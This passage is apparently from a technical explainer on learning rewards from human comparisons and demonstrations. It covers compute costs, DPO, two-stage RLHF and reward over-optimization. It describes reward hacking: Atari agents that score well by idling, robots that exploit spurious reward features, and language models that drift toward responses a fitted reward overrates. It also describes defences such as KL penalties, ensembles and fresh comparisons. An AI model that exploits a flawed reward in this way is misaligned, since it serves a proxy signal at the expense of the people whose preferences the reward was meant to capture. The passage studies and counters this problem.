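where |R| is the cost of one pass through the network. With 12 demonstrations of, say, 1,000 steps, 64 features and 100,000 samples, that is 12,000 passes and about 77 million multiplications instead of 1.2 billion passes. An earlier version of the method, in Brown and Niekum (2019), *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, counts the work by pairs instead of by demonstrations. Counting by demonstrations gives a lower cost, because each demonstration appears in eleven pairs and the learner needs to score it only once.

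All 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. The standard Bayesian method needed more than ten hours of reinforcement learning on an NVIDIA TITAN V graphics card for a single sample, so 100,000 samples would have taken over a century. These times reflect the hardware of 2019 and 2020.

To play the game, an agent still needs a policy for at least one of the sampled rewards. If optimizing that policy takes ten hours, it takes 120 times as long as drawing all the samples. The five-minute sampling time excludes pre-training the features, which took 60,000 updates on the same type of graphics card.

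With stored feature totals, evaluating a policy takes little computation, but finding the best one still takes a lot. A policy's average feature totals don't depend on the reward weights, so Brown and colleagues estimated them from 100 runs of the game and multiplied them by each sampled weight vector to get the policy's average return under each sampled reward. But the best policy changes with the weights, so the learner has to search again for each reward. In the racing game Enduro, two rewards derived from the same set of samples each needed their own training run. The policy trained on the average of the sampled rewards scored 488 points, while the one trained on the most probable reward scored 135.

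### What the policies cost

Each of those runs lasted 50 million game frames, with nine copies of the game running in parallel. Brown and colleagues did this for two rewards in each of five games. Christiano and colleagues write that Atari games take thousands of hours of experience to learn well. Their judges worked for between 30 minutes and five hours per task and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. No judge could have scored every interaction, so the project depended on using the fitted reward in the judge's place during policy optimization.

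Reward fitting can also involve a lot of computation, but it reuses the same recordings. For simulated robots, T-REX trained five reward networks, each on 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips. Each network therefore had at most 500,000 recorded states, which can be reused repeatedly without running the simulator. A policy's behavior changes as it learns, so policy optimization needs new trajectories throughout training.

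The new trajectories also explain how a policy can outperform the demonstrations it learned from. In Breakout, the best demonstration given to Bayesian REX scored 32 points, and the policy trained on the average reward scored 391. That method beat the best demonstration in all five games. The rankings indicated what counted as progress, but the agent had to play the games to learn how to make more of it.

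For language models, generating responses takes much of the time and compute in policy optimization. In one procedure from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), the policy generates 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the best and the worst. Each training pair therefore requires 25 new summaries, while reward fitting on human comparisons requires none. A reward model can also process all the tokens of a finished summary at once. The policy has to generate them one at a time, which is slower even when the total amount of arithmetic is similar.

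### Reward models that write before they score

Reward fitting can become expensive too. Some recent reward models write out their reasoning about a response before they score it. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, have the model write a "thought" o about a response y and then answer a question such as whether the response is good. The probability of "yes" serves as the response's strength, which corresponds to exp(βR). Judges' answers do not come with thoughts, so the likelihood has to average over every thought the model could have written:

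$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{o_1}[p(\text{yes} \mid y_1, o_1)]}{\mathbb{E}_{o_1}[p(\text{yes} \mid y_1, o_1)] + \mathbb{E}_{o_2}[p(\text{yes} \mid y_2, o_2)]}$$

The choice set still contains only two responses, but each strength is now a sum over a vast number of possible texts. Feng and colleagues estimate this sum from four sampled thoughts per response, each up to 1,000 tokens long. One comparison can therefore require generating 8,000 tokens, and two passes through their 20,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness can require 320 million. They trained on eight A100 or H100 GPUs.

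The model also has to learn which thoughts lead to correct judgments. This is a reinforcement learning problem in which the thoughts are the actions, so reward fitting again requires policy optimization. The table shows how often three-billion-parameter models built on Llama 3.2 picked the response that the data set marked as better.

| Reward model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Following instructions | Mathematics |
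|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry score | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| Ordinary score, with thoughts written in advance | 69.1% | 59.6% | 78.1% |
| Trained thoughts | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |
| Trained thoughts, without the factor 1 − p | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |

The pairwise gradient gives extra weight to unexpected choices through the factor 1 − p. Removing this factor lowered scores by 11.4 percentage points on helpfulness and harmlessness and by 19.5 in mathematics, far more than training the thoughts had raised them. On instruction following, the 2.9-point loss was about as large as the gain from training the thoughts. That training helped most in mathematics, where checking an answer takes several steps. It added only 1.3 percentage points for general helpfulness, so the model that needs less compute may be the better choice there.

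### The normalizer returns

Even with a perfect reward model, there is no cheap way to read off the best policy. Engineers who train language models usually start from a reference policy π_ref, such as the model before preference training, and penalize the new policy for moving away from it. With a penalty weight λ, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

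where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(τ) − log π_ref(τ) over the new policy's own trajectories. Now define

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\exp(R(\tau)/\lambda)}{Z_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad Z_{\text{ref}} = \sum_{\text{all }\tau}\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\exp(R(\tau)/\lambda)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z_{\text{ref}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

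The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero and equals zero only when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, whose formula contains a sum over all trajectories. If the reference policy is uniform and λ = 1/β, this sum is Z up to a constant factor, and π* is the maximum-entropy model of a demonstrator. Swamy and colleagues prove that when a network cannot represent π* exactly, optimizing the objective finds the representable policy closest to π* in the same divergence.

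The sum cancels if the learner only wants to know how much more likely one given response should be than another. To write a response, however, the policy must choose one piece of text at a time. Let s be the text so far and a the next piece. The best policy chooses a with probability

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\exp\left(\frac{V(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad V(s) = \lambda\log\sum_{c}\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid s)\exp(R(s,c)/\lambda)$$

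where c runs over all possible continuations of s, and V(s, a) is the value after a has been added. To choose even the first word correctly, the policy needs to know how well every possible response that starts with that word would turn out.

Suppose a language model has to write a program, and the reward is 1 if the program works and 0 otherwise. The reference model writes a working program once in a million attempts, and λ is 0.05. Working programs then have a total weight of 10⁻⁶ × e²⁰, or about 485, and the others have a weight of about 1. The best policy therefore writes a working program 99.8% of the time. But even with this formula, a learner still has to find a working program. If it estimates Z_ref from 1,000 attempts by the reference model, there is about a 99.9% chance that none of them work and the estimate is 1, when the true value is about 486. Guided cost learning has the same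 problem when its sampler misses trajectories with high returns.

An engineer can avoid training a policy by generating N responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest fitted reward. This works well when good responses are fairly common. If one response in ten is good, 22 attempts will include a good one 90% of the time. If one in a million is good, the same chance takes about 2.3 million attempts, and they have to be repeated for every new prompt. Policy optimization does much of this search in advance, during training.

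### Exploration and credit assignment

Reinforcement learning can do better than blind search if the reward also distinguishes between failures. Suppose writing the program involves three stages, each of which succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The learner needs a million attempts on average if only the finished program is rewarded, but about 300 if the reward also rises after each stage and the policy retains what worked.

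The form of the fitted reward therefore affects how much computation it takes to find a good policy. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks an agent trained on human comparisons did better than one trained on the true reward, and they suggest that the judges' answers gave the reward a more helpful shape. A reward fitted to the answers of judges who compare behavior by regret can help even more. If outcomes are certain and the fit is perfect, every step of the best policy has a reward of zero and every mistake immediately gets a negative reward, so the agent only has to pick the action with the highest immediate reward. But such a reward contains the solution to the planning problem, so a short list of comparisons can hardly determine it throughout a large environment.

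Without this kind of help, the learner has to work out which of many actions led to a good return, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose a response has 100 steps, and the choice at each step adds independent random variation to the return with a standard deviation of 1. The return then has a standard deviation of 10. If one action at some step is worth 1 more than another, and the learner tries each half of the time, it needs about 1,600 responses before the difference is twice its standard error. Learned estimates of each state's value reduce this number, but the learner has to train them too.

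Reward fitting can avoid exploration because it requires only information about what people want. In the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the trajectories that people or a language model compare do not have to exist. For a task such as setting pandemic restrictions, language models first propose measurable features, such as the share of the population in a critical condition and the severity of the restrictions. The learner then draws feature totals at random within plausible ranges, asks which of two imagined outcomes is better, and fits the reward weights without taking any steps in the environment. Some of the imagined outcomes may be impossible, such as few infections with no restrictions, but a preference between them can still be informative. Policy optimization, however, requires learning which outcomes are achievable and which restrictions lead to them, which takes a simulator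 or the real world. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that training a policy can be extremely resource-intensive even when the reward is fixed.

### No harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, and no easier

Once the reward network has scored the agent's steps, Christiano and colleagues write, "we are left with a traditional reinforcement learning problem". Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) formalize this idea in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proving that if preferences depend on a reward through a known model such as Bradley-Terry, existing reinforcement learning algorithms can learn from them with little or no added difficulty, provided the algorithms tolerate small errors in the reward.

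Small errors in the fitted returns are tolerable because they can cause only a small loss in true return. Suppose the fitted return of every trajectory is within ε of its true return. The fitted reward can then overestimate the return of the policy it ranks best by at most ε, and underestimate the return of the truly best policy by at most ε. Choosing the policy with the highest fitted return therefore loses at most 2ε in true return. The error must be within ε on every trajectory that either policy may produce, which a good fit to the compared pairs does not guarantee.

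The reduction also works in the other direction. Anyone with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and a known reward could use that reward to simulate a judge's comparisons. If learning from comparisons needed much less interaction with the environment than ordinary reinforcement learning, this trick would greatly reduce the interaction needed for ordinary reinforcement learning too. The hard cases, such as a tree of paths with only one good end, therefore stay hard. The learner still has to find the good path before a judge can recognise it.

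### Training a policy directly on comparisons

Some methods skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models. It starts from the formula for π* and solves it for the reward:

$$R(\tau) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} + \lambda\log Z_{\text{ref}}$$

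Z_ref depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when a judge compares two responses to the same prompt. Replacing π* with the policy π_θ being trained, and setting β to 1 in the Bradley-Terry model, gives

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_1)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_2)}\right)$$

An update needs four probabilities, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference model. The learner generates no text.

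These probabilities take little computation because a language model normalizes at every step, turning its scores for the possible next pieces of text into probabilities that add to one. For a response of 100 pieces and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes 100 sums of 50,000 terms each, or five million terms. The probability of the whole response is the product of the step probabilities, and these products already add to one over all 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses. A reward network doesn't normalize at each step, so turning its scores into probabilities requires a sum over all of those responses.

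In exchange, the network has to represent the solution to the planning problem and learn it from the comparisons alone. With λ = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 between two responses requires the policy to change their odds by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. It must do this by changing the probabilities of individual words, which also changes the probabilities of many other responses.

The DPO loss does not control how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the comparisons. Suppose the reference model produces A with probability 0.5, B with 0.4 and D with 0.1, and judges always prefer A to B. With λ = 1, a policy that produces A with probability 0.05, B with 0.0004 and D with 0.9496 has raised the odds of A over B by a factor of 100. It predicts the judges' choice with probability 0.99, but it produces D 95% of the time, even though D was never compared with anything. A learner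 that samples from its own policy would mostly generate D, and would calculate a divergence of about 2 from the reference model. The DPO loss includes neither the frequency of D nor this divergence. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof by Song and colleagues that methods of this kind need comparisons that cover more of the possible responses, because they cannot otherwise keep the policy close to the reference.

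Khorasani and colleagues note that DPO also tends to produce nearly deterministic policies, which reduces the variety of responses, and that its theory covers only single decisions and tasks where the outcome of each action is certain. The earlier gamble, which pays 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, shows why random outcomes are a problem. A winning clip and a losing clip contain the same action, so any policy gives that action the same probability in both. A method that scores clips by the policy's action probabilities must therefore predict that a judge is indifferent between them, but a judge who goes by outcomes, with β = 1, prefers the winning clip 98% of the time.

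Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead assumes that judges go by regret. Under the softmax rule, the log-probability of an action is β(Q(s, a) − V(s)), which is zero or less and measures how far the action falls short of the state's soft value. Adding this up over a clip gives −β times a soft version of the clip's regret, so the preference model becomes

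$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\left(\alpha\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a^1_t \mid s^1_t) - \alpha\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a^2_t \mid s^2_t)\right)$$

where α is a positive constant, and the original version also discounts later steps. Here the policy's own probabilities take the place of the planning that the regret model otherwise requires. The formula also applies to short clips and to tasks with random outcomes. With limited data, however, nothing forces these probabilities to agree with the way the environment works. In a state that resembles none of the recorded ones, the policy can only generalize from what it learned elsewhere.

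Khorasani and colleagues use the same formula without discounting. They prove that, for comparisons between single actions, minimizing this type of loss recovers the softmax policy if judges follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to soft action values. In a grid world with random outcomes, their method did better than methods that first fit a reward, and it came close to one that knew the true rewards. It also matched or beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on six control tasks. But the comparisons in those tasks came from action values the agent had learned from numerical rewards and its own experience, so it still relied on reinforcement learning.

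### Does the detour through a reward help?

Swamy and colleagues asked why training a reward model and then a policy often works better than training a policy directly on the comparisons. In theory, the extra step should not help. All of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons or from the model it started from, and the responses that the policy generates add none because the reward model labels them.

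They also prove that fitting a reward and then optimizing it is exactly equivalent to training the policy directly if the rewards the model can represent are exactly the log-probabilities of the policies in the policy class. Reward fitting and direct training then minimize the same Bradley-Terry loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same best function. If that function is log π, its softmax policy is exp(log π) divided by a sum that equals one, which is π. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus would therefore only recover the policy that direct training had already found. With a reference policy, the result also holds if the policy class contains the best solutions.

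SPIN pairs each demonstration with a response from the current policy and trains the policy to prefer the demonstration. Swamy and colleagues show that, with a linear loss, the average update is the same as in ordinary imitation of the demonstrations. The generated responses estimate the gradient of the policy's normalizing sum, but this sum is always one, so its gradient is zero. A reward network does need such samples, because its normalizing sum Z changes with the parameters.

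When Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarize text, the two-stage policy won more often than the direct policy, with GPT-4o as the judge. They started the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint, trained both on the same human comparisons, and used the DPO loss throughout. The direct policy trained on the human comparisons, while the two-stage policy trained on pairs that the reward model had picked from 25 generated summaries per prompt. Both policies had the same number of gradient steps and the same settings. A further round of training on generated summaries, with no new human judgments, also improved a policy that had already been trained directly.

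They then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply made the optimization easier. This test is incomplete, since it added new prompts instead of more responses to the old ones. The advantage remained when all the comparisons came from one policy, which suggests that reward models did not benefit mainly from more varied data. Weaker control over the distance from the reference policy could not explain the whole gap either, because both methods used the same regularizer.

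The most informative test compared three kinds of reward model: one that gave each response a single score, one that used the response's log-probability under a policy, and one that used the DPO formula with its reference policy. All three started from the same model and trained on the same data. The single-score model predicted held-out comparisons best, and the DPO formula did worst. The three ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many generated summaries.

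Swamy and colleagues conclude that many tasks have a gap between generation and verification: recognising a good response is easier than writing one. In their example of a maze, seeing that people prefer paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall may be enough to learn a reward, but learning a policy directly requires evidence about which way to turn in every cell. The first stage can therefore find a simple reward from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only policies that are good under some simple reward, whereas direct training searches all policies. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

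This explanation fits all of their results, but they present it as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Their controlled experiments cover one task and one family of models. Both methods took the same number of gradient steps, but the two-stage method used more computation because it had to generate and score 25 summaries for every prompt. Direct training may still be the better choice when computation is scarce, or when writing a good response is no harder than recognising one.

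## What happens when a policy is optimized outside the compared trajectories?

Policy optimization searches for trajectories with high fitted returns. Some of these trajectories are good, and others are bad ones whose returns the learner has overestimated. If no judge has compared a bad trajectory with any other, the comparison loss does not correct the overestimate, which can remain until a policy finds that trajectory.

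### How Z corrects an overestimate

Trajectories A, B and C again have returns of 2, 1 and 0, with β = 1. A fourth trajectory, D, has a true return of −3, but the reward network gives it 6. In a demonstration likelihood, D adds e⁶, about 403, to a partition function that would otherwise be about 11. The predicted probability of demonstrating A falls from 0.66 to 0.02, so the reward fits the demonstrations badly. Each demonstration of A, B or C lowers R(D) in proportion to the predicted probability of D, which is initially 0.97. R(D) keeps falling until the model predicts D as rarely as people demonstrate it, about once in 220 attempts.

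Comparisons among A, B and C, as before, leave R(D) uncorrected, however many answers the judge gives.

A demonstration learner loses this protection if its sampler misses D. This is why the reward in the almond-pouring task was reliable only where the sampler had explored. The penalty is justified only if people could have produced D.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a reward model can predict well on its training distribution and still lead to bad behaviour, because optimizing the policy changes the distribution. If D makes up one in a million recorded trajectories, overestimating its reward by 9 adds 0.000009 to the reward model's average error on the data, but the average error is 9 under a policy that always produces D. If a policy makes no trajectory more than C times as common as it is in the data, the reward model's average error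 on that policy's trajectories is at most C times its average error on the data. In this example, C is a million.

### A failure that more data does not fix

Zhu and colleagues prove that a learner trained on comparisons can keep choosing badly no matter how much data it gets. Their example is a bandit, a task that ends after one action. The reward is a weighted sum of three features, with true weights of −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

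| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | One with a₂ |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | None |

The comparisons between a₁ and a₂ determine the second weight. Only the single comparison between a₂ and a₃ provides information about the first weight, and the worse action, a₂, wins it with probability 0.27. If a₂ wins and n is large, the fitted first weight is positive, which makes a₁ and a₂ look better than a₃ and a₄. A policy that picks the action with the highest fitted reward then loses at least 1. More comparisons between a₁ and a₂ cannot correct this error, so the average loss stays at about 0.27 or more. The theorem guarantees a loss of at least 0.1 for any n above 1.

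The example depends on comparing a₂ with a₃ only once. If a fixed share of the comparisons covered that pair, the ordinary estimate would converge to the right weights. The rule of next comparing the worst-covered pair would also select that pair.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which judges a policy by the lowest value that the data make plausible. Let x be the policy's average features, v the features of a reference action, θ̂ the fitted weights, and Σ the same average of squared feature differences as in the earlier error bound. The learner maximizes

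$$(x - v)^\top\hat\theta \;-\; f\,\big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}(x - v)\big\|$$

where f is the bound on the estimation error, which shrinks as 1/√n. The second term is large if the comparisons carry little information about how the policy differs from the reference.

Let a₃ be the reference. For a₄, the length in the second term is about 1, because almost all comparisons concern the second weight, so the penalty shrinks to zero as n grows. For a₂, the length is √n, because only one comparison in n concerns the first weight. This growth cancels the decrease in f, so the penalty never disappears. With enough data, the pessimistic learner picks a₄, and its loss falls in proportion to 1/√n.

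Pessimism requires no extra labels, but it can reject good actions. If the true first weight were +1, a₁ would be the best action, and the penalty could still lead the learner to choose a₄. The guarantee is useful only if the comparisons cover the best policy, or at least some good policy, well. The computation is easy for a short list of features, but Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network, in which case engineers need approximations.

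### Doing nothing in two Atari games

Bayesian REX, the method of Brown and colleagues, is one way to measure this uncertainty. A user can look at both the mean and the 5th percentile of a policy's returns under the sampled rewards. Brown and colleagues fix the length of each weight vector at one to give the samples a common scale.

They noticed that longer games tended to have higher true scores. If the fitted reward gave a little for every step, a long game could look good even if the agent played badly, so they tested a policy that does nothing. In the table, the "partly trained" policies are the best of four that they took from different stages of training on the true score. The "most probable reward" policies come from optimizing the single most probable reward sample.

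| Game | Policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout | Doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, two more rankings | Most probable reward | 606.8 | 289 | 401 |
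| Breakout, two more rankings | Doing nothing | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, an idle agent survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps, while the partly trained policy lasts 2,965. The idle policy's mean predicted reward is about 0.001 per step, a nineteenth of the other policy's, but it collects this reward for 34 times as long, so its mean total is higher. Under some of the sampled rewards, each idle step has a slightly negative reward, which adds up to a very negative total over nearly 100,000 steps. The 5th percentile of the total therefore makes the problem visible even though the mean does not.

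The same test gave misleading results in Breakout. The idle policy never releases the ball, yet its 5th-percentile bound was 1.0, above the 0.5 of the weakest partly trained policy. The policy that scored 401 had by far the lowest bound. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings contained no evidence about hitting the upper layers of bricks. A good policy can therefore have a low bound because its behavior is unlike the demonstrations.

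Brown and colleagues then took one game from each of these two policies, ranked one above and the other below the original 12 demonstrations, and repeated the inference. The bounds now put the policies in the right order. The two games added 25 new pairs. Repeating the inference took little computation, much less than the policy optimization that had produced the high-scoring game.

### Accurate predictions and poor policies

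The feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the person's head is an example of causal confusion, in which the fitted reward responds to a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour in the data. Tien and colleagues found the same problem in two other tasks. In each, they used the true reward to label the comparisons, then trained one policy on the fitted reward and another on the true reward.

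| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with fitted reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the fitted reward gave a higher return to the policy trained on it than to the policy trained on the true reward, so the failures came from the reward and not from weak policy optimization. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the recorded trajectories, and the optimized arm folded up and spun much faster than in any of them.

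A larger reward network did not reliably help. Tien and colleagues used EPIC, a distance that depends on which states and actions the evaluator uses, to measure how far fitted rewards were from the true reward. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the reward's training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that the optimized policies visited (0.707 against 0.598). More data helped in one simpler task, in which a simulated animal has to run forwards. The reward fitted to the largest data set for that task scored the better policy higher.

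### Over-optimization in language models

In language models, researchers call this problem over-optimization. The fitted reward keeps rising during policy optimization while response quality starts to fall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A reference model produces three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The fitted reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score. Suppose the spurious score is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response has the highest reward. The table shows the best policy for two weights λ on the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

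| Policy | Probability of the rare response | Average fitted reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimization mostly shifts probability from the second response to the first, which is an improvement. Stronger optimization shifts it to the rare response.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in real language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the judge and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They then optimized against each one, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n responses. With d as the square root of the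 KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best of }n} = d(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta'\log d)$$

where α and β′ are fitted separately for each method. By the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β′ and is gone at twice that distance. By the second, it is gone at e times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

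With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons and larger reward models both raised the gold score. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. The study treats the gold model's judgments as correct even when they are mistaken, so it measures how well a reward model can substitute for another model, not how well it can substitute for people.

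Random error alone cannot easily explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the fitted reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A response whose fitted reward is 4 above average then has a gold reward that is, on average, only 2 above average. Optimization would raise the gold reward by less than the fitted reward, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that another mechanism is involved. Large errors on rare responses, as in the example above, would be enough to cause the fall.

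Training a policy directly on comparisons does not avoid the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO degrades in a similar way when the policy moves far from the reference model. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this can begin during the first pass through the data.

### Staying close to the reference policy

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the KL penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained, and Zhu and colleagues see it as a form of pessimism. Its formal protection is weak, because if the fitted rewards span a range W, the best policy can produce a response up to exp(W/λ) times as often as the reference model does. With W = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000. The penalty also keeps the policy near the training data only if the reference model resembles the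 source of the comparisons.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model, whatever the penalty's strength, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The penalty needs no new labels during training, only one extra evaluation of each response by the reference model. But it can keep the policy from reaching improvements further from the reference model, and choosing λ well requires an independent measure of quality.

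Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty on their robots. They trained a classifier to distinguish the reward's training data from the policy's behaviour, then subtracted the estimated divergence between the two from the reward. Performance got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the classifier's errors too. A language model's reference probabilities are exact, so the penalty does not have this weakness there.

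### Asking several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models fitted to the same comparisons from different random starting points. Where data are scarce, their scores may differ, and the learner can treat disagreement as a warning. Suppose five models give a strange response scores of 9, 2, 1, 2 and 1, and an ordinary one 3, 3, 2, 3 and 3. The strange response has the higher average, 3.0 against 2.8. The ordinary response ranks higher if the learner instead uses the lowest score (2 against 1) or subtracts half the variance from the average (2.7 against −1.6).

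Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the plain average over-optimized, but neither cautious rule did. All three improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which removed much of the gain.

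The ensemble needs no extra labels. Fitting and scoring take five times as much work, but the five 44-million-parameter models together are still much smaller than the 1.4-billion-parameter policy that Coste and colleagues trained. Its weakness is that all five models learn from the same data. If nearly every spoon in the data approaches from the front, all five may agree that moving the spoon further back is better.

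### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

If policy optimization finds D, an engineer can ask a judge to compare it with A. With fitted returns of 6 for D and 2 for A, the model gives D a 0.98 probability of winning. The judge goes by the true returns, −3 for D and 2 for A, and picks A with probability 0.99. Training on that choice lowers R(D) with a weight of 0.98, close to the weight of 0.97 it would have had with Z.

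*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) shows formally that, during over-optimization, a policy update that raises the fitted reward can also raise the reward model's loss on the new responses, which makes them informative for retraining. This happens only if the loss is sensitive to the errors the policy exposes and the KL penalty does not dominate the update.

This worked well with the two new rankings in Breakout, but Tien and colleagues had less success. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from the current policy, compared them with one another and with all the recorded ones, and trained the reward and policy further. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward predicted comparisons accurately. With 324 recorded trajectories, one such round takes 3,285 labels, which a simulator can supply but a person could hardly provide. Each round also requires more policy optimization.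 *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining on updated feedback slowed over-optimization in language models, with smaller gains in each round.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes continuously updating the reward model using the policy's hidden states, which are the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a response. In the paper's case study, a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The hidden states helped distinguish over-optimized responses from normal ones, but the illustration compares only eight of each.

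### Adding demonstrations

Demonstrations can restore the missing penalty. Lazzati and Metelli represent each piece of feedback as the set of rewards consistent with it. Combining feedback keeps only the rewards that appear in every set, so adding demonstrations to comparisons may reduce the ambiguity but cannot increase it. In the feeding task, if the demonstrator is optimal, a demonstration that ends at the mouth would rule out any reward that favors moving the spoon behind the head over what the demonstrator did.

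A few demonstrations may be enough, since they can exclude many rewards, but checking candidate rewards against a demonstration takes a lot of computation. It again requires solving the planning problem, or at least alternating between updating the reward and the policy, as in guided cost learning.

The penalty also applies to trajectories that are better than anything the demonstrators could do. In Breakout, the optimized policy far outscored every demonstration. Under a likelihood in which the demonstrators choose among all possible games, the absence of such high-scoring games would be evidence that those games have low reward, and this would lower the reward for playing well. If the demonstrators could not actually have chosen those games, combining the two kinds of feedback can exclude the true reward.
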